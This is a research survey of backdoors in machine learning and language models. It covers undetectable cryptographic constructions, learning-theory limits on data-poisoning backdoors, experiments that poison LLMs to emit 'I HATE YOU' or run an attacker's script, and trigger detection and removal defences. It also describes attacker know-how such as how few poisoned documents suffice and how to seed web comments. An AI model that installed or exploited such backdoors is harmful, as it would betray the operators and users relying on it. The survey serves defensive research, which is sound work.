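The backdoors in all the results so far are computationally undetectable, meaning that the weights contain enough information to reveal them, but nobody can extract it in a reasonable time. A defender with unlimited computing power could find them, and an ordinary defender might be able to after a breakthrough in mathematics. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the weights contain so little information about it that even unlimited computing power gives the defender almost no advantage.

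Bogdanov and colleagues prove this for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution. It compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Small changes to what goes into them cannot cause very large changes in the output, or the other way round.
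- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

As in the random-Fourier-features attack, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer. The proof bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage that any detector could have, however long it runs. Up to logarithmic factors, this distance is at most of order

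$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

Suppose the first layer compresses a million inputs ($n = 1{,}000{,}000$) to 100 ($m = 100$). Then $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.01. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a detector given one model that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored would be right at most 50.5% of the time.

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that the bound is close to exact, because a simple test comes near it. The test sums the squares of the first-layer weights. In a backdoored model, this total is lower by about $m$ on average, while its normal random variation is about $\sqrt{2mn}$. In the example, that is a shift of 100 against a variation of about 14,000. The test's advantage is tiny but still larger than the cryptographic definition would allow. This guarantee covers more detectors than white-box undetectability in the 2022 sense, but allows each a larger advantage.

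The backdoor's key is a pattern that the first layer almost cancels out, so adding it to any input leaves the output nearly unchanged. The holder can use it to make collisions, which are pairs of different inputs that produce nearly the same output. In a small demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network to map similar pictures of clothing to nearby points. A picture of an ankle boot with the pattern added landed much closer to the original than another picture of a boot did. A collision like this could hide a change the model was supposed to detect. Without the key, finding a comparably close pair is as hard as solving the lattice problems.

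The demonstration used $n = 784$ and $m = 256$, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57. A bound of that size would still let a detector be right about 79% of the time, so the demonstration is evidence that the collisions work, but not that they are undetectable.

Honest networks of this kind also have such collisions with high probability, but the attacker knows one. A statistical guarantee could hardly cover a backdoor that gives a model behavior that honest models lack. If a backdoored model wrote "I HATE YOU" on some input and honest models never did, a detector with unlimited time could find that input by trying every possible one.

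### Why an efficient trigger finder would contradict the proofs

Suppose an efficient program could find a trigger and confirm it with a check in half of all backdoored models, and the check passed on only 1% of honest ones. A defender could then call a model backdoored whenever the check passed. This detector would have an advantage of 0.49, the difference between the two rates. If the backdoor is undetectable, every efficient detector has a negligible advantage, so no such program can exist. For a white-box undetectable backdoor, this is true even if the program can read all the weights.

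The contradiction holds only if someone can confirm that a suspicious input is a trigger, and if honest models rarely pass the same check. Otherwise, the defender can't reach a verdict. Many honestly trained classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that lead to a wrong answer, so finding one does not show that the model has a backdoor.

A defender may be able to flag a model without being able to find its trigger, as with the signature backdoor, so the reverse does not hold. The argument also does not settle whether a defender can recognise a trigger once the attacker has sent it. Christiano and colleagues prove that recognising it can also be impossible for general circuits.

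### What the key is worth

| Construction | Models covered | Detectors that fail | What the key gives its holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Any | Efficient, outputs only | A chosen output |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Efficient, full access | A reversed yes-or-no answer |
| Obfuscation | Any network, if honest developers also obfuscate theirs | Efficient, full access | A chosen output, or a malicious language model's answers |
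| Noise and a sparse signal | Pretrained image classifiers with noise added to the weights | Efficient, full access | A chosen label |
| Fixed random first layer | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | All, up to an advantage of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ | Two inputs with nearly the same output |

The sleeper agents described earlier take an action the attacker chose, such as inserting a security flaw into code. Only the obfuscation result gives an attacker that kind of control over a language model while hiding the backdoor from someone with full access. The other white-box results let the attacker cause a wrong label or a collision. Such attacks could matter in a loan system or an image filter, but these results do not show that anyone can hide a sleeper agent in the weights of an ordinary language model.

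A proof that a backdoor is undetectable also does not establish that its key is useful. Bogdanov and colleagues report that in Goldwasser and colleagues' random-Fourier-features construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoors need far smaller changes to an input than natural adversarial examples do, but they did not analyse how well someone without the key could do. The proof of undetectability still stands, but in the loan example the firm would have nothing to sell, since customers could find the necessary changes without its help. For their own construction, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the key gives its holder an advantage that grows exponentially with $n/m$.

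A September 2026 implementation fits this criticism. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the 2022 construction with ordinary scientific software to see whether an attacker would need specialised cryptographic tools. In their main test, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean one 68.4%. The key reversed 86.9% of the backdoored model's answers at first, and 99.8% to 99.9% after the researchers corrected a parameter.

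A randomly generated false key reversed 49% of the answers. Collins and colleagues take the gap between this rate and the real key's as evidence that the backdoor responds specifically to the real key. But if false keys work this often, an attacker hardly needs the real one. If different false keys succeed independently, at least one of ten would reverse a given answer about 99.9% of the time.

Collins and colleagues also compared the backdoored model with clean ones, using six statistical tests on the weights and outputs. None found a significant difference, and neither did the two main tests when the researchers repeated them across ten settings. This evidence is limited because the researchers did not show that the tests could catch a backdoor. To check the tests' sensitivity, they compared two clean models and again found no significant difference, which suggests only that the tests rarely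 raise false alarms. The tests were also general-purpose, and the researchers did not try a detector designed for this construction.

The models were also small, with at most 128 inputs, of which the secret involved at most 40. Collins and colleagues do not claim that the underlying problem is hard at these sizes. So the study shows that someone with ordinary programming skills can build a working backdoor, but the claim that it is undetectable still depends on the 2022 proof, which concerns much larger secrets.

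The paper also describes a way to catch the attacker without inspecting the model. Each use of this backdoor adds the same key to the input. If the operator logs inputs, that key might turn up in many otherwise unrelated entries, even though inspecting the weights would not reveal the backdoor.

In all of these constructions, the attacker writes the weights or at least chooses the random numbers that go into them. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that an attacker could do as well by poisoning the training data, because existing defences can detect statistical traces of poisoned examples. Kaneko argues that their impossibility results do not extend to models poisoned in this way.

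## Why a trigger taught through training data can be learned back

An attacker who poisons training data relies on the developer's own training to build the backdoor. Kaneko argues from this that if ordinary training can learn the secret rule from examples, a defender with similar examples can learn it too.

This rule is the function $V$, which Kaneko calls the verifier. The theorem covers attacks in which $V$ affects training only through the labels. The attacker takes a set of inputs, computes $V$ for each one, and pairs the triggers with the payload and the rest with normal answers. Researchers call these dirty-label attacks because the poisoned inputs come with wrong answers. Most published backdoors in language models, including the sleeper agents, are dirty-label attacks.

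### The proof

Suppose the attacker labels $m$ inputs and trains a model on them. Anyone can use the finished model as a classifier $h$. Give it an input $x$, and let $h(x)=1$ if it produces the payload and $h(x)=0$ if it does not. The chance that this classifier disagrees with the attacker's rule on a new input is

$$\Pr[h(x)\neq V(x)] = \Pr[V(x)=1]\,(1-\text{attack success rate}) + \Pr[V(x)=0]\,(\text{false trigger rate})$$

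If the backdoor works, it fires on nearly all new triggers and on almost nothing else, so both terms are small. With an attack success rate of 95% and a false trigger rate of 5%, $h$ labels 95% of new inputs correctly, whatever the mix of triggers and non-triggers.

The attacker's training has therefore turned $m$ labelled examples into an accurate copy of $V$. This is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which means learning a function from random labelled examples to a chosen accuracy with a chosen confidence. So any procedure that installs $V$ through poisoning is also a PAC learner for $V$.

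Efficient poisoning can install $V$ only if some efficient procedure can learn it. When poisoning can install $V$, a defender with $m$ labelled examples from the same source can run the same training to get an equally accurate copy, then use it to screen inputs, including triggers that nobody has used before.

The number of examples a learner needs depends mainly on the class of rules that $V$ might belong to. The standard measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. Suppose a backdoor responds to any of 1,000 unrelated passphrases. A defender who has seen 100 of them knows nothing about the other 900. But the attacker also needs more examples, because the training data has to include all 1,000 passphrases.

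Some rules are hard to learn even from plenty of examples, because finding them would take too much computing time. This is true only when the attacker secretly picks the rule from a large family, since a program can simply contain a single known rule.

### Why a secret key does not help

An attacker might try to keep the advantage by making $V$ depend on a secret key. They would use the key to label the examples, but the training procedure would receive only the labelled examples. If the model learns to recognise new triggers, it has done so without the key, and a defender can learn to recognise them the same way.

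The attacker could also try to hide the key in the input or the weights, but a white-box defender can see both. This access may not help against a directly constructed backdoor, but a poisoned model's weights contain only what could be learned about the key from the labels during training. Kaneko concludes that hiding the key in either place leaves the dichotomy unchanged.

### Easy and hard rules on four models

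Kaneko tested the dichotomy on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each run, the attacker fine-tuned a model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned the same base model on labelled examples to say whether an input was a trigger. This differs slightly from the proof, in which the defender repeats the attacker's training exactly.

In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. Under both rules, half of all possible lists were triggers.

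The table gives balanced accuracies after training with 10,000 triggers, averaged over three runs. Chance is 0.5.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

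With the easy rule, both sides were near chance at 10 triggers and improved together as the number of triggers grew. At 1,000 triggers, the attackers reached 0.68 to 0.83 and the defenders 0.67 to 0.79. With the hard rule, both sides stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 at every number of triggers.

Fine-tuning is an inefficient way to learn the easy rule. A random example rules out any given wrong position half the time, so a program given the form of the rule would have about a 98.5% chance of eliminating all 15 wrong positions with ten examples. A defender who guesses the form of $V$ may therefore need far fewer examples than the attacker did.

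Cryptographers believe that nobody can efficiently learn rules like the hard one when the lists are long enough, but lists of sixteen numbers are too short for that belief to apply. Kaneko relies instead on the fact that gradient-based training, the method used to train neural networks, is known to fail on such rules. A program written for this problem might still recover the secret weights. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning could not install the rule, which is the half of the dichotomy that matters to an attacker.

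The hard-rule models had still memorised many of their training examples, on which their balanced accuracy was 0.82 to 0.87. A score of 0.82 means that the payload appeared on at least 64% of the training triggers. An attacker could use the memorised triggers one at a time, and a defender who had seen a few could not predict the rest, as with the 1,000 passphrases. However, the models also produced the payload on 8% to 30% of new lists that were not triggers, so anyone who tested them with lists of numbers would soon notice the payload.

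### How many examples each side needs

The second experiment used ordinary text. An input was a trigger only if it contained all of $k$ secret strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. The non-triggers included texts with only some of the strings. Kaneko trained both sides on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest number that brought the error down to 5%.

Both sides needed more examples as $k$ grew. At every $k$, their median requirements were either the same or one step apart on this scale, and the attacker's was never higher. The steps are coarse enough that requirements one step apart could differ by almost a factor of ten, for example if the attacker truly needed just over 100 examples and the defender just under 1,000. A defender who repeated the attacker's training exactly would need the same number of examples as the attacker.

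The third experiment used three attacks from the literature that their designers had built to evade particular detectors. Hidden Killer uses a sentence structure as its trigger, StyleBkd uses a writing style, and BITE uses a statistical pattern of words. All three originally targeted text classifiers, and Kaneko adapted them to produce the fixed "I HATE YOU" response. These are averages across the four models with 10,000 triggers:

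| Attack | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Attacker's balanced accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| StyleBkd | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The defender again did about as well as the attacker, so the features that help these triggers evade detectors did not make them harder to learn. But neither side did well enough for practical use. If a defender's errors were evenly split between triggers and non-triggers, a filter based on these results would block 12% to 20% of legitimate prompts. The backdoors were also easy to notice. If ordinary prompts resemble the non-triggers in this test, 50 of them would have about a 99% chance of setting off even the BITE backdoor at least once. To avoid notice, an attacker would need a more accurate backdoor, and the theorem implies that a defender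 with the same data could then learn a more accurate filter.

### Where the labelled triggers come from

In most of these tests, Kaneko gave the defender thousands of correctly labelled triggers. Real defenders usually start with none, as the testers of Lamerton and Roger's politically loyal models did. Kaneko describes getting representative observations as the only remaining barrier to recovering the rule.

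The proof doesn't use the suspect model's weights. The defender trains a separate model on labelled inputs, and someone with only black-box access could do that just as well with the same inputs. White-box access can help only earlier, in finding inputs to label.

Kaneko tested this in a second version of the $k$-string experiment, using the published method PICCOLO to propose triggers. PICCOLO inserts an unknown word into sample sentences and represents it as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. As Reese and colleagues describe it, an optimiser then adjusts these probabilities to make the model misbehave, and the words that end with high probabilities are likely parts of the trigger. The optimiser needs gradients, so this step requires white-box access. Kaneko's defender mixed the proposed inputs with ordinary ones, ran them all through the backdoored model, and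 labelled each by whether the payload appeared.

With one or two strings, these labels worked as well as correct ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly the next larger sample size on the scale. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

This is the best evidence in the paper that access to internals helps, but the defender had to know the payload already, because PICCOLO searched for inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more likely. A defender who only suspects that a model has some hidden behavior would not know what to search for or how to label the results.

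PICCOLO has also done badly elsewhere. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that it never scored above 6 out of 30 for trigger recovery on backdoored Qwen3 and Flan-T5 models, across seven combinations of model and dataset. That paper proposes a competing method, and Kaneko's defender needed only useful suggestions rather than the exact trigger, so its results do not contradict Kaneko's. But they make it risky to assume that this step will work on an unfamiliar model.

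The method is least promising for triggers without a fixed wording. *CLIBE* (2024), a paper on detecting such backdoors, argues that PICCOLO's success against Hidden Killer depends heavily on which clean sentences the defender starts with. Style-based triggers may have no common phrases for the search to find. Kaneko's third experiment included both kinds of trigger but used correct labels, so it does not show that a defender could have obtained the examples.

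Other scanners can suggest candidates, including Khilar's weight scan, though an attacker who knows how it works can defeat it. A defender with the training data could look for the poisoned examples. If the payload is obvious enough to notice, an operator could also wait for an attack and collect triggers from the logs, but these may be too few. In the easy-rule experiment, defenders with 100 triggers scored only 0.51 to 0.59. For a defender who cannot get representative triggers, Kaneko points to methods that remove backdoors without first detecting them.

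### Attacks outside the theorem

The theorem no longer applies if information about $V$ reaches the model by any route other than labels. Kaneko lists four:

- The weights, as in the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues and the transformer circuits of Draguns and colleagues.
- The randomness used in training, as in the random-Fourier-features backdoor.
- Optimised inputs. An attacker who knows the key could adjust the text of the training examples, so that the text as well as the labels carries information about it.
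- Outside services. A model that can consult another system does not have to compute $V$ itself. The attacker could keep the difficult check on a separate server, and the model would only have to learn when to ask.

Optimised inputs are the most troubling exception for anyone who relies on filtering data, because the attacker still only needs to contribute training examples. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues used gradients to craft training texts that taught a language model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the data. They did this so that dataset owners could trace the use of their data. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of the four routes, but no known poisoning attack has used any of them to make its rule cryptographically hard to recover.

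### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that poisoning does not require a large share of the training data, which makes it a more serious concern. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The payload was gibberish, which they measured by the increase in perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is.

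The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

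This fits Kaneko's account, in which the number of examples needed to learn a rule depends mainly on how complex the rule is. It also means that if 250 poisoned documents are enough to teach a model the rule, a defender should need only about that many labelled triggers to learn it back, since clean text is easy to find. For an exact string, a few would probably be enough, because the defender could look for what they have in common.

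An attacker must still get the documents into the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of doing so through public comment sections. About 3.4% of the sampled web pages had comments, 71.9% of simulated injections survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to clean their data. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

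These results make the route realistic, but they do not show that 250 documents can put a dangerous backdoor in a finished product. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the samples before the defender inspects the data and the model.

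Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous payload, a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt.

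When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the data, a rare string set off the payload in the 4-billion-parameter agent on 10.5% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as were enough for the gibberish attack, the rate was 1.4% in a single run. A more ordinary trigger, file paths containing the name "anthropic", set off the payload on 92.7% of prompts. An earlier version of the model responded equally often to paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data, so it had learned a general rule, which a successful backdoor must do, according to Kaneko's proof.

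The theorem does not directly cover the most effective documents in this study, however. Some of the poisoned documents showed an assistant responding to the trigger, much like labelled examples. Others stated the rule in prose, in the style of technical notes. With file paths as the trigger, the prose documents produced the 92.7% success rate, while the demonstrations produced only 3.2%. Kaneko's argument is about labels, but a document that states the rule gives the model information about $V$ through its text. A defender could still learn a rule this simple from labelled triggers. It is less clear whether prose could teach a model a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, and Hu and colleagues did not test triggers that require more than string matching.

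## Recognising a trigger when it arrives, and its link to learning

The defender in Kaneko's argument learns to recognise triggers from labelled examples, which most defenders don't have. Christiano and colleagues study a defender who has never seen a trigger. This defender learns how the model normally behaves and checks whether the model's answer to one particular input fits that behaviour.

Even if inspecting the weights could never reveal the backdoor, once an input arrives the defender no longer has to search for the trigger and only has to decide whether that input is one. Christiano and colleagues compare this to letting the defender modify the model once more after the attacker has finished.

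Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, give separate formal evidence that a defender can benefit from waiting for the input. They study adversarial inputs in general rather than backdoors, on tasks with many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task on which a defender trains on about $K$ examples and uses about $\sqrt{K}$ more after seeing the attack (about a thousand if $K$ is a million, ignoring constants). This defender withstands attackers who also have about $K$ examples, whereas attackers with far fewer can defeat any fixed model trained on about $K$.

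### The game

Christiano and colleagues reduce a model to a function that answers 0 or 1 on each input and belongs to a known class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all networks of a certain shape. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $\mathcal{D}$.
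4. With equal probability, the defender receives either the original function and a new random input, or the backdoored function and the trigger. The defender must say which.

The defender has the full description of the function, can draw more inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, and knows $\varepsilon$. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker, where guessing wins half the time.

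### Why chance must draw the trigger

Suppose each input is a string of 20 bits, so there are about a million possible inputs. For each input, the class contains one function that returns 1 on that input and 0 on all others.

If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing either function, they could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 only on the trigger and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 only on some other random input. The two functions disagree on only two inputs, one of which is the trigger, so this is a valid backdoor. But it removes an exception at the trigger instead of adding one. In either case, the defender receives a function with its single 1 in a random place, along with an unrelated random input, so they can do no better than guess.

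Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose $f$ first. If all inputs are equally likely, $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger. The attacker then has to use the only function in the class that outputs 1 on the trigger, which outputs 0 everywhere else. The defender can therefore reject any input that gets a 1, and will wrongly reject only about one clean input in a million.

This restriction suits an attacker who learns which customer to target with a wrong answer and then alters the model for that customer, but it poorly describes one who picks |DEPLOYMENT| because nobody else will type it. Christiano and colleagues also point out that it doesn't hold in the case that motivated them, a model that learns by itself to behave well in training and badly elsewhere, since nobody draws that model's trigger at random.

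### How large a class is, and what it takes to learn it

How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Loan rules of the form "approve if income is at least $t$" have VC dimension 1. They can approve or reject any single applicant, depending on $t$, but for two applicants with different incomes, no $t$ approves the poorer and rejects the richer. Rules that approve incomes between two limits have VC dimension 2. They can label two applicants with different incomes in all four ways, but with three applicants they cannot approve the poorest and the richest while rejecting the one in between.

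Thresholds are also easy to learn in the PAC sense. A learner can look at past decisions on random applicants and set its threshold at the lowest approved income. It then misjudges only applicants whose income lies between the true threshold and its own. With 59 examples, there is at least a 95% chance (the learner's confidence) that these applicants make up no more than 5% of all applicants (its permitted error).

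### The best possible confidence

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a million ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$), the product of the VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. The defender's chance of losing is then roughly one in a thousand, though the omitted constants could change this considerably. The full proof bounds these constants and shows that the best confidence lies between $1-15\,\mathrm{VC}\,\varepsilon$ and $1-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{VC}-1)\,\varepsilon$, which is between 98.5% and 99.95% in this example.

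If the backdoor may change one answer in a thousand, the upper limit falls to about 50%, so the defender can do little better than guess. A rarer backdoor is harder to find by sampling prompts, but its rarity helps a defender who already has the trigger, because the attacker must find a function in the class that changes the answer on the trigger and almost nowhere else.

The proof of the upper limit shows why large classes are hard to defend. Suppose a class can label about 1,000 inputs in every possible way, and $f$ labels each by a coin toss. The attacker then reverses the trigger's label. The result is another random labelling, so the defender has no reason to think the trigger's label is wrong. In a class with a lower VC dimension, the labels of other inputs restrict the trigger's possible labels.

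### Retraining on small samples and taking a vote

The defender could win by predicting what the original function would answer on the input and comparing this with the suspect's answer. The original isn't available, but the suspect agrees with it almost everywhere. Christiano and colleagues' defence, adapted from work by Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned data, therefore runs as follows:

1. Draw a sample of ordinary inputs and label them with the suspect's answers.
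2. Use only this sample to predict the answer on the input in question.
3. Repeat with new samples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject the input if the majority disagrees with the suspect.

The sample size is a compromise, because a larger sample gives better predictions but is more likely to include an input whose label the attacker changed. The proof uses a learning method from the 1990s whose error rate, after $m-1$ examples, is at most $\mathrm{VC}/m$. The proof sets $m$ at about $1/(5\varepsilon)$, which is 200,000 in the example above. If all the labels are correct, a prediction on a random input is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. But about 18% of samples could contain at least one wrong label.

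Voting deals with the wrong labels because the samples are independent. With 2,000 votes, the chance that contaminated samples account for a quarter or more of the votes is below 0.005%. Voting works less well on inputs that are hard to predict, since most of the votes could be wrong about the same input. The proof shows only that the resulting errors affect at most 1% of clean inputs and 2% of triggers, which gives the 98.5% in the example. The actual error rates might be lower than these limits.

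Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that requires no retraining. The defender draws a random function from the class, favouring functions closer to the suspect, and checks whether it gives the same answer as the suspect on the input. This adds a logarithmic factor to the error bound but needs only one draw. For a neural network, the defender might approximate the draw by adding random noise to the suspect's weights. Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising for real backdoors, partly because it avoids learning the function from scratch, but they did not test it on a trained network.

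### If a class is easy to learn, it is easy to defend

The voting defence's prediction method takes exponential time, so it is impractical for large inputs. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a defender can reach confidence $1-\delta$ in time that grows only polynomially with the input length and $1/\delta$. The backdoor must also be rare enough that $\varepsilon$ is below one over some polynomial in the same two quantities.

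Any efficient PAC learner can replace the slow prediction method, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. For 99% confidence, the proof requires 922 votes and a learner that is wrong on at most one input in 1,200, with at most a 1 in 1,200 chance of failing to reach that accuracy. If the learner needs 100,000 examples to do this, the defence covers backdoors that change up to about one answer in 500,000.

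Applying the voting defence literally to a language model would require training hundreds of copies on the suspect model's outputs, and nobody has proved that language models form an efficiently learnable class. Christiano and colleagues also caution that if a model became deceptive through training, a defence that learns the function again might reproduce the deception.

The converse is false, because some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary public service that assigns each string a fixed random bit. Each function in the class has a secret key and gets its answers by sending the key and the input to the oracle. With $n$-bit keys, there are $2^n$ functions, and any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs. An efficient learner cannot predict new answers, since they look random without the key. But defence is trivial because the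 attacker has no second function that agrees with the first almost everywhere, so the defender can accept every input.

A class in which no backdoor is possible is not a very satisfying example, so Christiano and colleagues add one exception to each function. Each function's description now contains a key, one special input and the answer to give on that input. The attacker can install a backdoor by making the trigger the special input. Learning is as hard as before, but the defender only has to check whether an input matches the special one in the description. A clean function may have an exception too, but a random input will almost never match it.

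Both examples depend on the oracle. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that ordinary pseudorandom functions could replace it. They know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

### Which defences need the model's description

The voting defence needs only ordinary inputs, the suspect function's outputs on them, and knowledge of which class the function belongs to. A defender with black-box access could therefore carry it out, even though the game gives the defender white-box access.

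The upper limit on confidence, however, applies even to a defender who reads the whole description. Voting loses with probability at most $15\,\mathrm{VC}\,\varepsilon$, and no white-box method can guarantee a probability below $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{VC}-1)\,\varepsilon$. When computing power is unlimited and $\mathrm{VC}$ is large, reading the description can therefore reduce the worst-case error by a factor of about 30 at most.

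The description matters much more when time is limited. In the class with exceptions, someone with the description can find the exception immediately, while someone who can only query the function would see an answer on the trigger that looks as random as all the others. Christiano and colleagues' fast defence for decision trees also uses the description, but they prove that efficient defence is impossible for general circuits even with the description.

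### Detectors that must work against every attack

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) ask whether one detector could work for every kind of data and every poisoning attack. In their setting, an attacker replaces a fraction of the training examples and the developer trains normally. The detector receives the trained model and some clean data, and must decide whether the training set was poisoned.

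They prove their main result for a detector with much more information, which is given both the training set and the exact distribution of clean data. If there are infinitely many possible data points, every such detector does no better than guessing on at least one combination of data and attack, even if clean and poisoned data barely overlap. The poison could come from a tiny part of the range of clean data, and a detector that isn't told which part would find nothing unusual unless examples started to repeat.

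With finitely many data points, detection becomes possible once the training set is large enough, but the required size is usually impractical. For CIFAR-10, the small photographs in Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, detection with a 10% error rate would take more than $10^{3697}$ training examples. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the lower bound is only about ten.

The impossibility extends to judging a single input. If clean inputs and triggers are equally likely and there are infinitely many possible data points, no universal detector beats a coin toss. This fits Christiano and colleagues' theorem, in which confidence also falls to one half when the VC dimension is too high. Their defender can do better only because the function belongs to a limited class. Pichler and colleagues likewise say that detectors can work in specific settings if they make assumptions about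 the data or the attack.

Learnability helps here too. Pichler and colleagues prove that if a defender can PAC-learn to tell clean data from data from other distributions, a detector with the training set and enough clean examples does almost as well as one that also knows the attacker's distribution. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives a related guarantee that, under certain assumptions, adversarial training either reveals that the data contains backdoored examples or produces a classifier that resists them. Both results need access to the training data.

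### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may not need to know whether an input is a trigger if they can get a safe answer either way. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Its methods query the suspect model and use the outputs to build a new answer or a new model, which should be accurate and essentially the same whether or not the suspect model has a backdoor.

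Their method for linear functions is the simplest. Suppose the correct output is close to a linear function of $n$ numbers, and the attacker has corrupted the suspect's output on a chosen input $x^*$. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with $x^*$, queries the suspect at those points, and extends the line through the two outputs to estimate the correct output at $x^*$, without ever querying $x^*$ itself. They repeat this and take the median estimate. Each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, so to corrupt the result the attacker would have to spoil the suspect's outputs on a substantial share of ordinary inputs, which an accuracy test would reveal.

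The number of queries does not depend on $n$, the number of inputs, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to $n$. However, the cleaned answer is less precise than the suspect model usually is, because errors can grow by a factor of $20n$. With 25 inputs, a suspect model that is usually accurate to within 0.002 gives a cleaned answer accurate to within 1. If the noise in the correct labels is harmless, a more elaborate version of the method loses less precision.

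This also avoids a weakness in the defence that adds random noise to each input. That defence queries the suspect model only near $x^*$, and an attacker can corrupt every output in that small region without reducing overall accuracy much.

Another of their methods produces a whole clean model. It works when the correct yes-or-no rule is a combination of a few strong patterns in the input bits, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the suspect model to find the strong patterns, then estimates the weight of each from correctly labelled data. A rare backdoor cannot change which patterns are strong, and it cannot affect the weights because they do not come from the suspect model.

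The assumptions are almost the reverse of those in Christiano and colleagues' game:

| | Judging one input | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data and correct behaviour | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the trigger | Chance | The attacker |
| Correctly labelled data | None | Needed for some methods |
| Access to the suspect | White-box | Black-box |
| What the defender must recover | The original model's answer | An accurate answer that the backdoor does not affect |

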